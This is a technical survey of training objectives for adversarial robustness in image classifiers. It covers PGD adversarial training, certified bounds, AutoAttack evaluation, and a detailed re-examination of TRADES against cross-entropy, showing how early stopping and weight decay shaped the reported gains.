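# Simple and principled training objectives for adversarial robustness

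## How robustness is defined, trained for and measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Mądry and Kolter give the usual illustration in their 2018 conference tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*. A network labels a photograph "pig" with 91 percent confidence, but after an attacker adds a pattern scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, the same network labels the result "airliner" with 99 percent confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. The attacker computes the pattern from the network itself, so it is not random noise. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example.

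*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial vulnerability to the way changes too small to notice add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the worst direction changes the score by εmn, and n is in the hundreds or thousands for an image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, such shifts of 0.25 raised the error of a linear classifier to 99.9 percent. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so training on it is less useful. Networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of attacked digits, compared with 17.9 percent for the same kind of network trained on attacked digits.

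That last result uses the simplest defence, which is to attack the network throughout training and fit it to the attacked inputs with the ordinary training loss. This doesn't prove that the finished network is robust, though, and researchers have proposed many objectives with a firmer justification. It is hard to judge how much robustness those objectives add, and how much they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and increase computing time, unless all three have fixed definitions.

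### The threat model and the error that matters

A claim of robustness is meaningful only relative to a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Usually this set contains every change δ whose size, in a chosen norm, is at most ε. The L-infinity norm lets each pixel value change independently by up to ε, whereas the L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common choice is an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

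These sets only roughly approximate the changes a person would not notice. Rotating or shifting a picture can also fool good classifiers, but sets with a small ε do not include those changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) considered only L-infinity changes and left richer notions of similarity to later work. They also pointed out that ε can be too large to make sense. An earlier paper had reported 70 percent accuracy at ε = 0.7 on pixels between 0 and 1, but an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle.

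Given a threat model, the quantity one wants to minimise is the robust 0-1 error, the share of inputs for which some allowed change causes a misclassification:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the classifier with weights }\theta\text{ gets }x+\delta\text{ wrong}\}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and y is the correct label. Equivalently, we can define a mistake as a negative margin, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The robust 0-1 error then counts the inputs whose margin some allowed change can make negative.

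Gradient descent cannot minimise this error directly. As the weights vary, the error changes only in jumps, when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error. The usual one is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. On a misclassified input $p_y$ cannot exceed one half, so cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.69. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is therefore an upper bound on the 0-1 error, and driving its average towards zero drives the error down as well.

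In ordinary training, replacing the error with an upper bound is an old and well-understood practice. It is more problematic when an attacker is involved. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) objected that an attacker who raises the upper bound does not necessarily raise the error.

### PGD adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote training as a contest between two optimisations, with the surrogate loss ℓ in place of the 0-1 error:

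$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network. The attacker looks for the allowed change with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses $\theta$ to minimize that loss (the outer minimum). For the attacker they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is strictly an ascent because it increases the loss. Under an L-infinity limit, one training update on one image runs as follows.

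1. Draw a starting change δ at random from the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point x + δ. Keep only its sign, and move each pixel by a step α in that direction.
3. Project back onto the allowed set. For this threat model that means clipping each entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and each pixel to its valid range. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
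4. Treat the attacked image as an ordinary training image. Compute cross-entropy on it and take a gradient step on the weights.

The last step ignores that different weights would have led to a different attack. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attacker has found the exact maximum, but neither condition holds for a real network. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They conceded that an isolated point of much higher loss could still exist.

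Their CIFAR-10 recipe used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on pixels from 0 to 255. The trained network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1 percent against an attack with a single gradient step, 50.0 percent against seven steps and 45.8 percent against twenty. The length of training also matters. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) gave the name "robust overfitting" to a fall in robust test accuracy late in training while the robust training loss keeps improving.

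### A classifier with an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two classes, the attacker's problem has a closed-form solution. Suppose the weights are (2, −1) with no constant term, the input is (1, 0.5), the label is +1, and ε = 0.2 in the L-infinity norm. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a positive score means the correct answer. The most damaging attack lowers the first coordinate, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative, each by the full 0.2. This changes the input to (0.8, 0.7) and reduces the score to 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9.

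The drop of 0.6 equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 3, and no other allowed change produces a bigger one. Cross-entropy for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−score)) for a label of +1. It comes to about 0.20 on the clean input and 0.34 on the attacked one. For a general label y of +1 or −1, weights w and constant b, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(\epsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\right)\right)$$

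so a trainer can minimise it directly and never run an attack. (Goodfellow and colleagues derived the result; the formula as they printed it is right for the label +1.) The input stays correctly classified for every ε below 0.5, the point at which the worst-case score reaches zero.

The calculation works because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the weights alone determine the best direction to change each pixel. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input. A direction that lowers the margin at first may raise it further into the allowed set, and two changes that are each harmful alone may cancel when combined. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that the worst case has no single simple expression even for a linear model with three or more classes, and no analytical form at all for deep networks. Finding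 the exact worst case for a neural network is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network.

### Bounds from below and from above

Since the true worst case is out of reach, every practical method works with something below it or something above it:

$$\text{loss under an attack}\ \le\ \text{true worst-case loss}\ \le\ \text{certified upper bound}$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) places the two main families of training method in this chain of inequalities. The left-hand inequality holds because any attack tries only some of the allowed changes. The right-hand one holds because a verification method computes a range guaranteed to contain every output the network could give under the allowed changes, then takes the loss at the worst end of that range.

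The linear example illustrates all three terms. An attacker who changes only the first coordinate lowers the score to 1.1, for a loss of 0.29. The true worst-case loss is 0.34. Without the exact formula, we can bound the loss using Euclidean lengths. No allowed change is longer than 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.283, and the weight vector has length √5 ≈ 2.236, so the score cannot fall by more than their product, 0.632. The score therefore cannot go below 0.867, which proves that the input is safe and gives a certified loss of 0.35, slightly above the true worst case.

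PGD adversarial training minimizes the left-hand term, the loss under the attack. This loss can be low while the true worst-case loss is high, if the attack misses stronger perturbations. Certified training minimizes the right-hand term, or a mixture containing it. Since this term is an upper bound on the true loss, lowering it limits the true loss too. However, the bound can be far above the true loss, and the network then loses accuracy by meeting a stricter requirement than any real attack would impose. Melis and colleagues describe lower standard accuracy as the usual result for such networks.

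### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack, and certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that it is right under every allowed change. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines certified accuracy through complete verifiers, which are programs that can in principle settle every case. Hard cases often need an unreasonable amount of computation, so an input without a certificate may still be safe. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, and its certificate holds with a stated high probability.

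Certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the robust accuracy measured with an attack. Occasionally the certified and measured accuracies are close. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for provability in 2020 had a certified accuracy of 93.32 percent and an accuracy of 93.96 percent under the strongest available attacks, so its true robust accuracy was known to within 0.7 points. The published attack result for the same network had been 96.38 percent, which was too high by at least 2.4 points.

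Such errors all make a defence look more robust than it is, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist and the evaluator counts each miss as a success for the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD itself to its fixed step size, which has a large effect on the result and which evaluators often tuned badly, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is very confident, $p_y$ rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, though it changes none of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein did the opposite to a CIFAR-10 defence that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019, dividing its scores by a constant. PGD was almost useless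 against the original network, because nearly all gradient entries were zero, but it measured robustness far more accurately after the division. Hiding gradients without removing the adversarial examples is called gradient masking.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- APGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point it has found.
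- APGD on a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. This loss divides the gap between the correct and the target score by a spread among the network's own top scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect on it.
- FAB, also aimed at nine classes, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake and not for the highest loss within a fixed limit.
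- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

A test input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks. Three of the CIFAR-10 results, for L-infinity changes of about 8/255, show why the ensemble needs different kinds of attack. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly. The last two defences are the one by Atzmon and colleagues and another that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020.

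| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Against the Xiao defence, FAB found no adversarial examples and the gradient-free Square attack did best, but the four attacks together broke images that Square alone had missed. Across 49 models, the ensemble lowered the published robust accuracy for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models, some of which fell to zero. PGD adversarial training lost only three points, and several defences reported to be more robust than it turned out to be weaker.

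AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. However, AutoAttack scores are not always comparable. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB, one of the attacks, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. It gives reasons to think that this mattered little for its models, but leaving out attacks can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. Masked gradients can also occur with well-established training methods. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the evaluation literature, reports that Li and colleagues found them at certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights in networks trained with TRADES, a popular loss that penalises changes in the prediction under attack. A robust accuracy is therefore of little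 use without the name and settings of the attack.

### Cost, ease of optimisation and the word "principled"

The compute needed for training and evaluation can be counted in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the scores for an input, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per image and update. Each PGD step adds one more of each, so seven-step training takes about eight times as much compute as ordinary training, and ten-step training about eleven times. Training with a one-step attack takes only twice as much. Evaluation takes more compute per image but happens once. The two APGD parts of AutoAttack, at 100 iterations per run, take 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes on an image that the model still classifies correctly after every run.

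How hard an objective is to optimise is separate from how much computation it takes. Liu and colleagues proved that for a linear model a large enough ε makes zero weights the best solution, so the classifier gives every input the same answer. In the two-dimensional example, with that one input and no constant term, any ε above 1 has this effect, because the attacker can then reverse the sign of both coordinates and no choice of weights gives a positive worst-case score. For deep networks, they showed that the gradient of the worst-case loss can jump between neighbouring sets of weights because the worst-case input jumps, and that the possible jumps grow with ε. Their CIFAR-10 networks got stuck near their starting weights when ε was large. To address this, they varied ε on a schedule during training, which improved robust accuracy without additional computation.

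Training methods that need little computation have mixed results. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks trained on one-step attacks at large ε learned to handle the examples those attacks produce but had no resistance to PGD. Interval bounds, by contrast, are a quick and loose way to compute a certified upper bound, yet they train better networks than tighter bounds do. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who hold that tighter bounds add discontinuities to the objective and make it harder to optimise.

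"Principled" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Mądry and colleagues used it to describe their min-max problem, which has since become the simple baseline that others try to improve on. In later work, it can mean that a theorem guarantees low robust error when the loss is low enough. Such theorems usually assume the exact worst-case input or the best possible classifier, neither of which is found in training.

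Robey and colleagues offer another kind of justification by correcting how the game between attacker and trainer is formulated. They call the min-max problem on the 0-1 error "principled, yet intractable" and the standard surrogate method "efficient, yet misaligned". They propose that the attacker target the margin while the trainer keeps using cross-entropy. Their argument establishes what the attacker should maximise, but a gradient search may not find that maximum.

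Finally, an objective may be principled because it contains a provable bound. The network can then have a certificate for an individual input that holds against every attack within the threat model, known or unknown. The certificate is valid regardless of how well training went, since anyone can check it on the finished network.

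## TRADES against cross-entropy with early stopping

TRADES ("tradeoff-inspired adversarial defense via surrogate-loss minimization") is the best-known attempt to improve on PGD adversarial training by changing the loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) derived it from an upper bound on robust error in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. On CIFAR-10 they reported a robust accuracy of 56.6 percent under a 20-step PGD attack, against 47.0 percent for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Later experiments traced most of this lead to when each team stopped training and to weight decay, a standard training setting. The loss itself accounted for only one or two points, so the lead is weaker evidence for deriving a loss from a theorem than its size suggests.

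### Splitting the robust error

The derivation starts with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network that outputs a single score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. An input adds to the robust error if some allowed change leads to a wrong prediction, and there are two ways for this to happen. Either the network already misclassifies the unaltered input, which Zhang and colleagues count as natural error, or it classifies the input correctly but the decision boundary passes within ε of it, which they count as boundary error. No input can be in both groups, so

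$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Lowering one part of the robust error can raise the other. In the TRADES paper's toy example, the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that matches every flip has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so the robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that always outputs +1 is wrong on half the inputs, and because it has no boundary, its robust error is also 50 percent. Someone who cares about both kinds of error therefore needs a way to weight them.

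Both parts count mistakes, so both need a surrogate loss. Let φ be one for two classes, such as the logistic loss log₂(1 + exp(−α)), where α is the score times the label. For the natural error, Zhang and colleagues use a classical result about losses that are classification-calibrated. A loss has this property if forcing the score to take the less likely sign always raises the lowest average loss one can reach. For such a loss, a small excess loss implies a small excess error, and a known function ψ converts between them. (For the hinge loss, ψ is simply the identity.)

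The step for the boundary error is elementary. If an attacker can push x across the boundary, some allowed x′ has a score that is zero or has the opposite sign, so the product f(x)f(x′) is at most zero. Take a decreasing φ with φ(0) ≥ 1. Then φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for this x′, whatever positive number λ is. The average of its worst case is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. Putting the two steps together gives the theorem:

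$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and a star marks the lowest value any classifier could reach. The last term compares the predictions on the attacked and clean inputs without using a label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images, as Carmon and colleagues soon did.

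A companion theorem shows that no tighter bound holds in every case, because some data distribution, classifier and λ come arbitrarily close to attaining this one. To check how tight the bound is on real images, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s at ε = 0.1. The two sides of the inequality differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they considered very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the actual error.

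### From the theorem to the loss in use

The training objective departs from the theorem in two places. Zhang and colleagues dropped the function ψ⁻¹ to keep the implementation simple and relied on λ to make up for it. For more than two classes they replaced φ with a multiclass loss such as cross-entropy, and they openly list this extension as a heuristic. In the form that later papers use, with β in place of 1/λ, the objective is

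$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

where p(x) is the full list of class probabilities for x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between predictions p and q is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes. It is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they move apart.

The theorem holds for any data distribution and any two-class classifier, provided that the maximum is exact. The KL version lacks this guarantee even with two classes. To bound the boundary error, a penalty has to stay above some fixed positive value whenever an attack flips the prediction, and the KL divergence does not. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.51 on the clean input and 0.49 on the attacked one. The boundary error on this input is 1, but the divergence is only 0.0008. With β = 6 the whole objective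 is 0.678, which is below log 2 ≈ 0.693, the smallest cross-entropy a misclassified input can have. The same happens for any larger β if the two probabilities are close enough to one half.

Adversarial cross-entropy on the same input is −log 0.49 = 0.713, which is above log 2, as it must be. So the simple loss, divided by log 2, is still an upper bound on the robust error when the attack is exact, whereas TRADES in its usual form is not. An upper bound is a modest guarantee, and it doesn't settle whether minimising the surrogate leads to the lowest possible robust error, which is a question of consistency. Still, the derivation of TRADES is best read as motivation for the loss, and experiments have to establish how useful the loss is.

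In code, a TRADES update differs little from an update in PGD training. The attack maximises the divergence, using the same signed steps and projection. It can't start at the clean input, where the divergence is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so Zhang and colleagues first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On CIFAR-10 they then take ten steps of size 0.007 with ε = 0.031. The weight update uses the clean image as well as the attacked one, which adds roughly one forward and one backward pass and raises the total from about eleven to about twelve times the compute of ordinary training.

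### One input under both losses

Take two classes and an input whose correct class has probability 0.7 before the attack and 0.5 after it. The clean cross-entropy is −log 0.7 = 0.357. The divergence is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.5}=0.2355-0.1532=0.0823$$

With β = 6, the penalty is 0.494 and the TRADES loss is about 0.85. PGD training computes its loss from the attacked prediction alone, which gives −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. With β = 1, the TRADES loss would be 0.44, and it equals the PGD loss when β is about 4.1.

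How each loss changes with the predictions matters more than these totals. If the attacked probability is fixed at 0.5 and the clean probability varies, adversarial cross-entropy stays at 0.69 because it ignores the clean prediction. The TRADES loss with β = 6 is lowest, at about 0.62, when the clean probability is 0.57. Lowering a higher clean probability toward 0.57 therefore reduces the TRADES loss without making the network any more robust. In a real network the two predictions move together, so the calculation indicates only the direction in which TRADES pushes the clean prediction.

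Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with that pressure. They varied β on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. As β increased from 0.1 to 1 to 5, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5 to 44.7 to 50.6 percent, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3 to 87.0 to 81.7 percent. On MNIST, the same change in β lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. They suggested this was because the digits are easier to classify.

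### Early stopping removes the lead

Zhang and colleagues used β = 6 and a larger network, a 34-layer Wide ResNet, for their main comparison. Its clean accuracy was 84.9 percent, 2.4 points below that of the network of Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST the two methods had nearly the same robust accuracy, at 96.07 and 96.01 percent. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed changes 11 percent larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

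None of these comparisons held the rest of the training procedure fixed. Rice and colleagues showed how much the stopping point matters by repeating PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and recording the robust test error throughout. They trained for 200 epochs (passes over the data) and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. The robust error under PGD fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, an increase of 8.2 points due to robust overfitting.

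The effect also occurred on datasets other than CIFAR-10. Under L-infinity attacks, the final robust error was higher than the best value by 6.6 points on SVHN (photographed house numbers), 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), and 22.8 points on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the rise was smaller, at 2.7 points. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves but did not prevent the rise, and their best checkpoints were worse. Larger networks reached lower robust error, but it still rose later in training. The cause is still debated. Robey and colleagues link it to the attacker and trainer using the same surrogate loss.

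TRADES already benefited from early stopping. Its published code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends training at epoch 76, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained to the end of their schedule. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for longer, its robust error rose from 44.1 percent at the best checkpoint to 50.6 percent. The reported advantage of TRADES therefore came from comparing a TRADES network near its peak robustness with a PGD-trained network well past its own peak.

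With early stopping for both, the order reversed, and plain PGD training had lower robust error than TRADES. Under the same 20-step attack, its best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3 percent, compared with the 43.4 percent that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues also used a slightly stronger PGD attack, which gave 43.2 percent for plain training and 45.0 percent for TRADES. They describe the architectures as identical, but their own network had 28 layers and Zhang and colleagues list 34, a difference that, if anything, should have favoured TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from new algorithms.

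A weakness of this comparison is that Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its error on the test images, which lets information from the test set leak into training. They acknowledged the problem and measured its size by setting aside 1,000 training images for validation, training a ResNet-18 on the rest, and stopping where the robust error on the held-out images was lowest. The resulting network had a robust test error of 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. This 0.2-point bias is far too small to explain the eight-point swing.

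They then looked for a better remedy than early stopping. Penalizing large weights, blanking out patches of each image and blending pairs of images all left the final robust error between 48.8 and 55.2 percent. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping brought a clear improvement, to 40.2 percent.

### Weight decay and the missing points

Early stopping could not be the whole explanation. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed that even without early stopping, the PGD-trained networks of Rice and colleagues were much more robust than the original ones. TRADES had used early stopping and was still less robust. Pang, Yang and colleagues compared the training settings of about twenty published methods and found that hardly any two used the same ones.

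The most influential difference was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Published values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Pang and colleagues ran plain PGD training on the same 34-layer Wide ResNet at each common value and picked the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255.

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
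|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| 0.0002 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| 0.0005 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |

Changing only the weight decay shifted robust accuracy by more than 7 points under PGD and by 5.8 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who tunes weight decay for clean accuracy would have no reason to notice the effect. Plots of the decision boundary suggested that stronger decay leaves a wider margin around the inputs.

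The TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, and this difference is enough to change which method scores higher. When Pang and colleagues ran TRADES with its original settings, it reached 51.5 percent under AutoAttack, below the 52.2 percent of adversarial training with cross-entropy and the settings of Rice and colleagues. With a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES reached 53.8 percent. At a slightly smaller ε of 0.031, it reached 54.6 percent, and the retrained networks took the lead in the AutoAttack ranking among networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Carmon and colleagues had already reached 59.5 percent with extra unlabelled images.

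So both earlier comparisons were unfair, the first to cross-entropy and the second to TRADES. Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with a baseline that had overfitted, and Rice and colleagues compared a well-tuned baseline with a TRADES network whose weight decay was too low.

Results are still sensitive to the training recipe. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) propose penalizing a network for responding strongly to changes in the directions where the density of the training data varies fastest. When they added this penalty to TRADES on CIFAR-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 7.4 points without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops) and by 1.3 points with horizontal flips. With the full set of augmentations, which is normal practice, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2 points. They suspect that the density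 estimate no longer fits the altered images, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### What the loss is worth under one recipe

A fair test changes only the loss. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, a DeepMind study of more than 150 robust networks. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with each loss, used a separate validation set for early stopping, and tested the result against a strong combination of attacks. For plain adversarial training, they report the average of ten runs. For each of the other losses, they trained two networks and kept the one with the better validation score, which gives those losses a slight advantage. That advantage can't be large, because the spread across the ten plain runs was only about 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

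They also tested MART, or Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. Like TRADES, it seeks a better balance between clean and robust accuracy, but its loss treats misclassified training examples differently from correctly classified ones in order to concentrate training on the examples that still need it. The figures below are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images. The extra data is 500,000 originally unlabelled photographs that a separate classifier labelled.

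| Loss | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial cross-entropy | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

TRADES beat plain training by 1.1 points without the extra data and by 1.0 with it. Gowal and colleagues presented this as contradicting Rice and colleagues, and it does contradict their ranking of the two methods. MART matched TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone but lost more clean accuracy, and it fell just below plain training with the extra images.

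Their results also show why a PGD evaluation could miss the advantage of TRADES. Without extra data, adversarial training with cross-entropy and TRADES scored 53.87 and 53.85 percent under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin. The 1.1-point gap appeared only under the stronger combination of attacks. Rice and colleagues had relied on PGD, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of attack. Weak attacks overstate the robustness of MART even more. In the most extreme case, a 70-layer MART network trained with extra data had 71.1 percent accuracy under 20-step PGD and 60.6 percent under the strong combination, which Gowal and colleagues attributed to gradient masking.

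Two more sets of results allow the same comparison. One comes from the networks that Pang and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. The other comes from *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which trained a ResNet-18 with each loss and averaged three runs. Each pair of figures in the next table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for training without extra data.

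| Source and network | Plain training | TRADES | Change in clean | Change in robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 84.9 / 50.8 | 82.7 / 51.9 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Pang and colleagues, Wide ResNet, 34 layers | 86.1 / 52.2 | 84.0 / 53.8 | −2.0 | +1.6 |
| Pang and colleagues, the same at double width | 87.0 / 53.3 | 85.9 / 54.2 | −1.1 | +1.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, ResNet-18, β = 6 | 83.6 / 45.8 | 81.5 / 48.0 | −2.1 | +2.2 |
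| Wu and colleagues, ResNet-18, β = 3 | 83.6 / 45.8 | 83.6 / 46.9 | 0.0 | +1.1 |

With an equal recipe, the TRADES loss raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one to two points, compared with the 9.6 points the original comparison had suggested, and usually lowers clean accuracy by one or two points. The last row is the most favourable to TRADES, because with β = 3 it gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy as plain training. This is an improvement in the trade-off itself, but the result comes from one small network.

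Adversarial training with cross-entropy can also trade some clean accuracy for robustness if it uses larger perturbations than the test does. Gowal and colleagues trained with perturbations of up to ε = 9.6/255 and tested at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.8 to 51.8 percent, within 0.1 points of TRADES, and clean accuracy was 83.6 percent, about 0.9 points higher than with TRADES. With the extra photographs, the larger ε gave 58.8 percent robust accuracy, 0.7 points below TRADES. TRADES did not gain comparably from a larger ε.

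Averaging the network's weights helped as much as changing the loss, and it also adds little computation. Gowal and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during training and used the averaged weights for testing. This added 1.4 points to plain training without extra data and 0.7 points with it. Their strongest networks combined weight averaging with TRADES, more layers and a different activation function. These gains may differ when researchers train on large amounts of generated data.

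Mixing the two methods shows that the gain from TRADES comes from its training loss. When Gowal and colleagues attacked with cross-entropy and trained on the TRADES loss, robust accuracy without extra data rose to 52.8 percent, the best of all the combinations. It fell to 48.5 percent when they attacked with the KL divergence and trained on plain cross-entropy. Pairing the TRADES loss with its matching KL attack helped only with extra data, where standard TRADES was ahead by half a point.

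### Is TRADES easier to optimise?

If the multiclass loss has no guarantee, its advantage needs another explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that TRADES is easier to optimise because it splits one hard task into two smaller ones. PGD training tries to move the prediction on the attacked input directly to the label, while TRADES moves the clean prediction to the label and the prediction on the attacked input to the clean prediction.

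For two classes they prove that the split lowers the total. Let the correct class have probability p on the clean input and a lower probability q on the attacked one. At β = 1 the TRADES loss is smaller than adversarial cross-entropy by

$$(1-p)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

which cannot be negative as long as the attack lowers the probability of the correct class. In the example with 0.7 and 0.5 the difference is 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.25, which is the gap between 0.69 and 0.44. Wu and colleagues infer that a trainer can afford to raise β above 1 and so put more weight on robustness.

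The inequality is correct, but it only weakly supports the conclusion, because a lower loss is not necessarily an easier one. Halving any loss makes it smaller without changing the best weights. At β = 6, the most common setting, the inequality no longer holds in the example, since 0.85 is more than 0.69. The proof also requires the clean prediction to lie on a straight line between the label and the attacked prediction. This is always true with two classes, but with ten, an attack can break this condition by shifting probability among the wrong classes.

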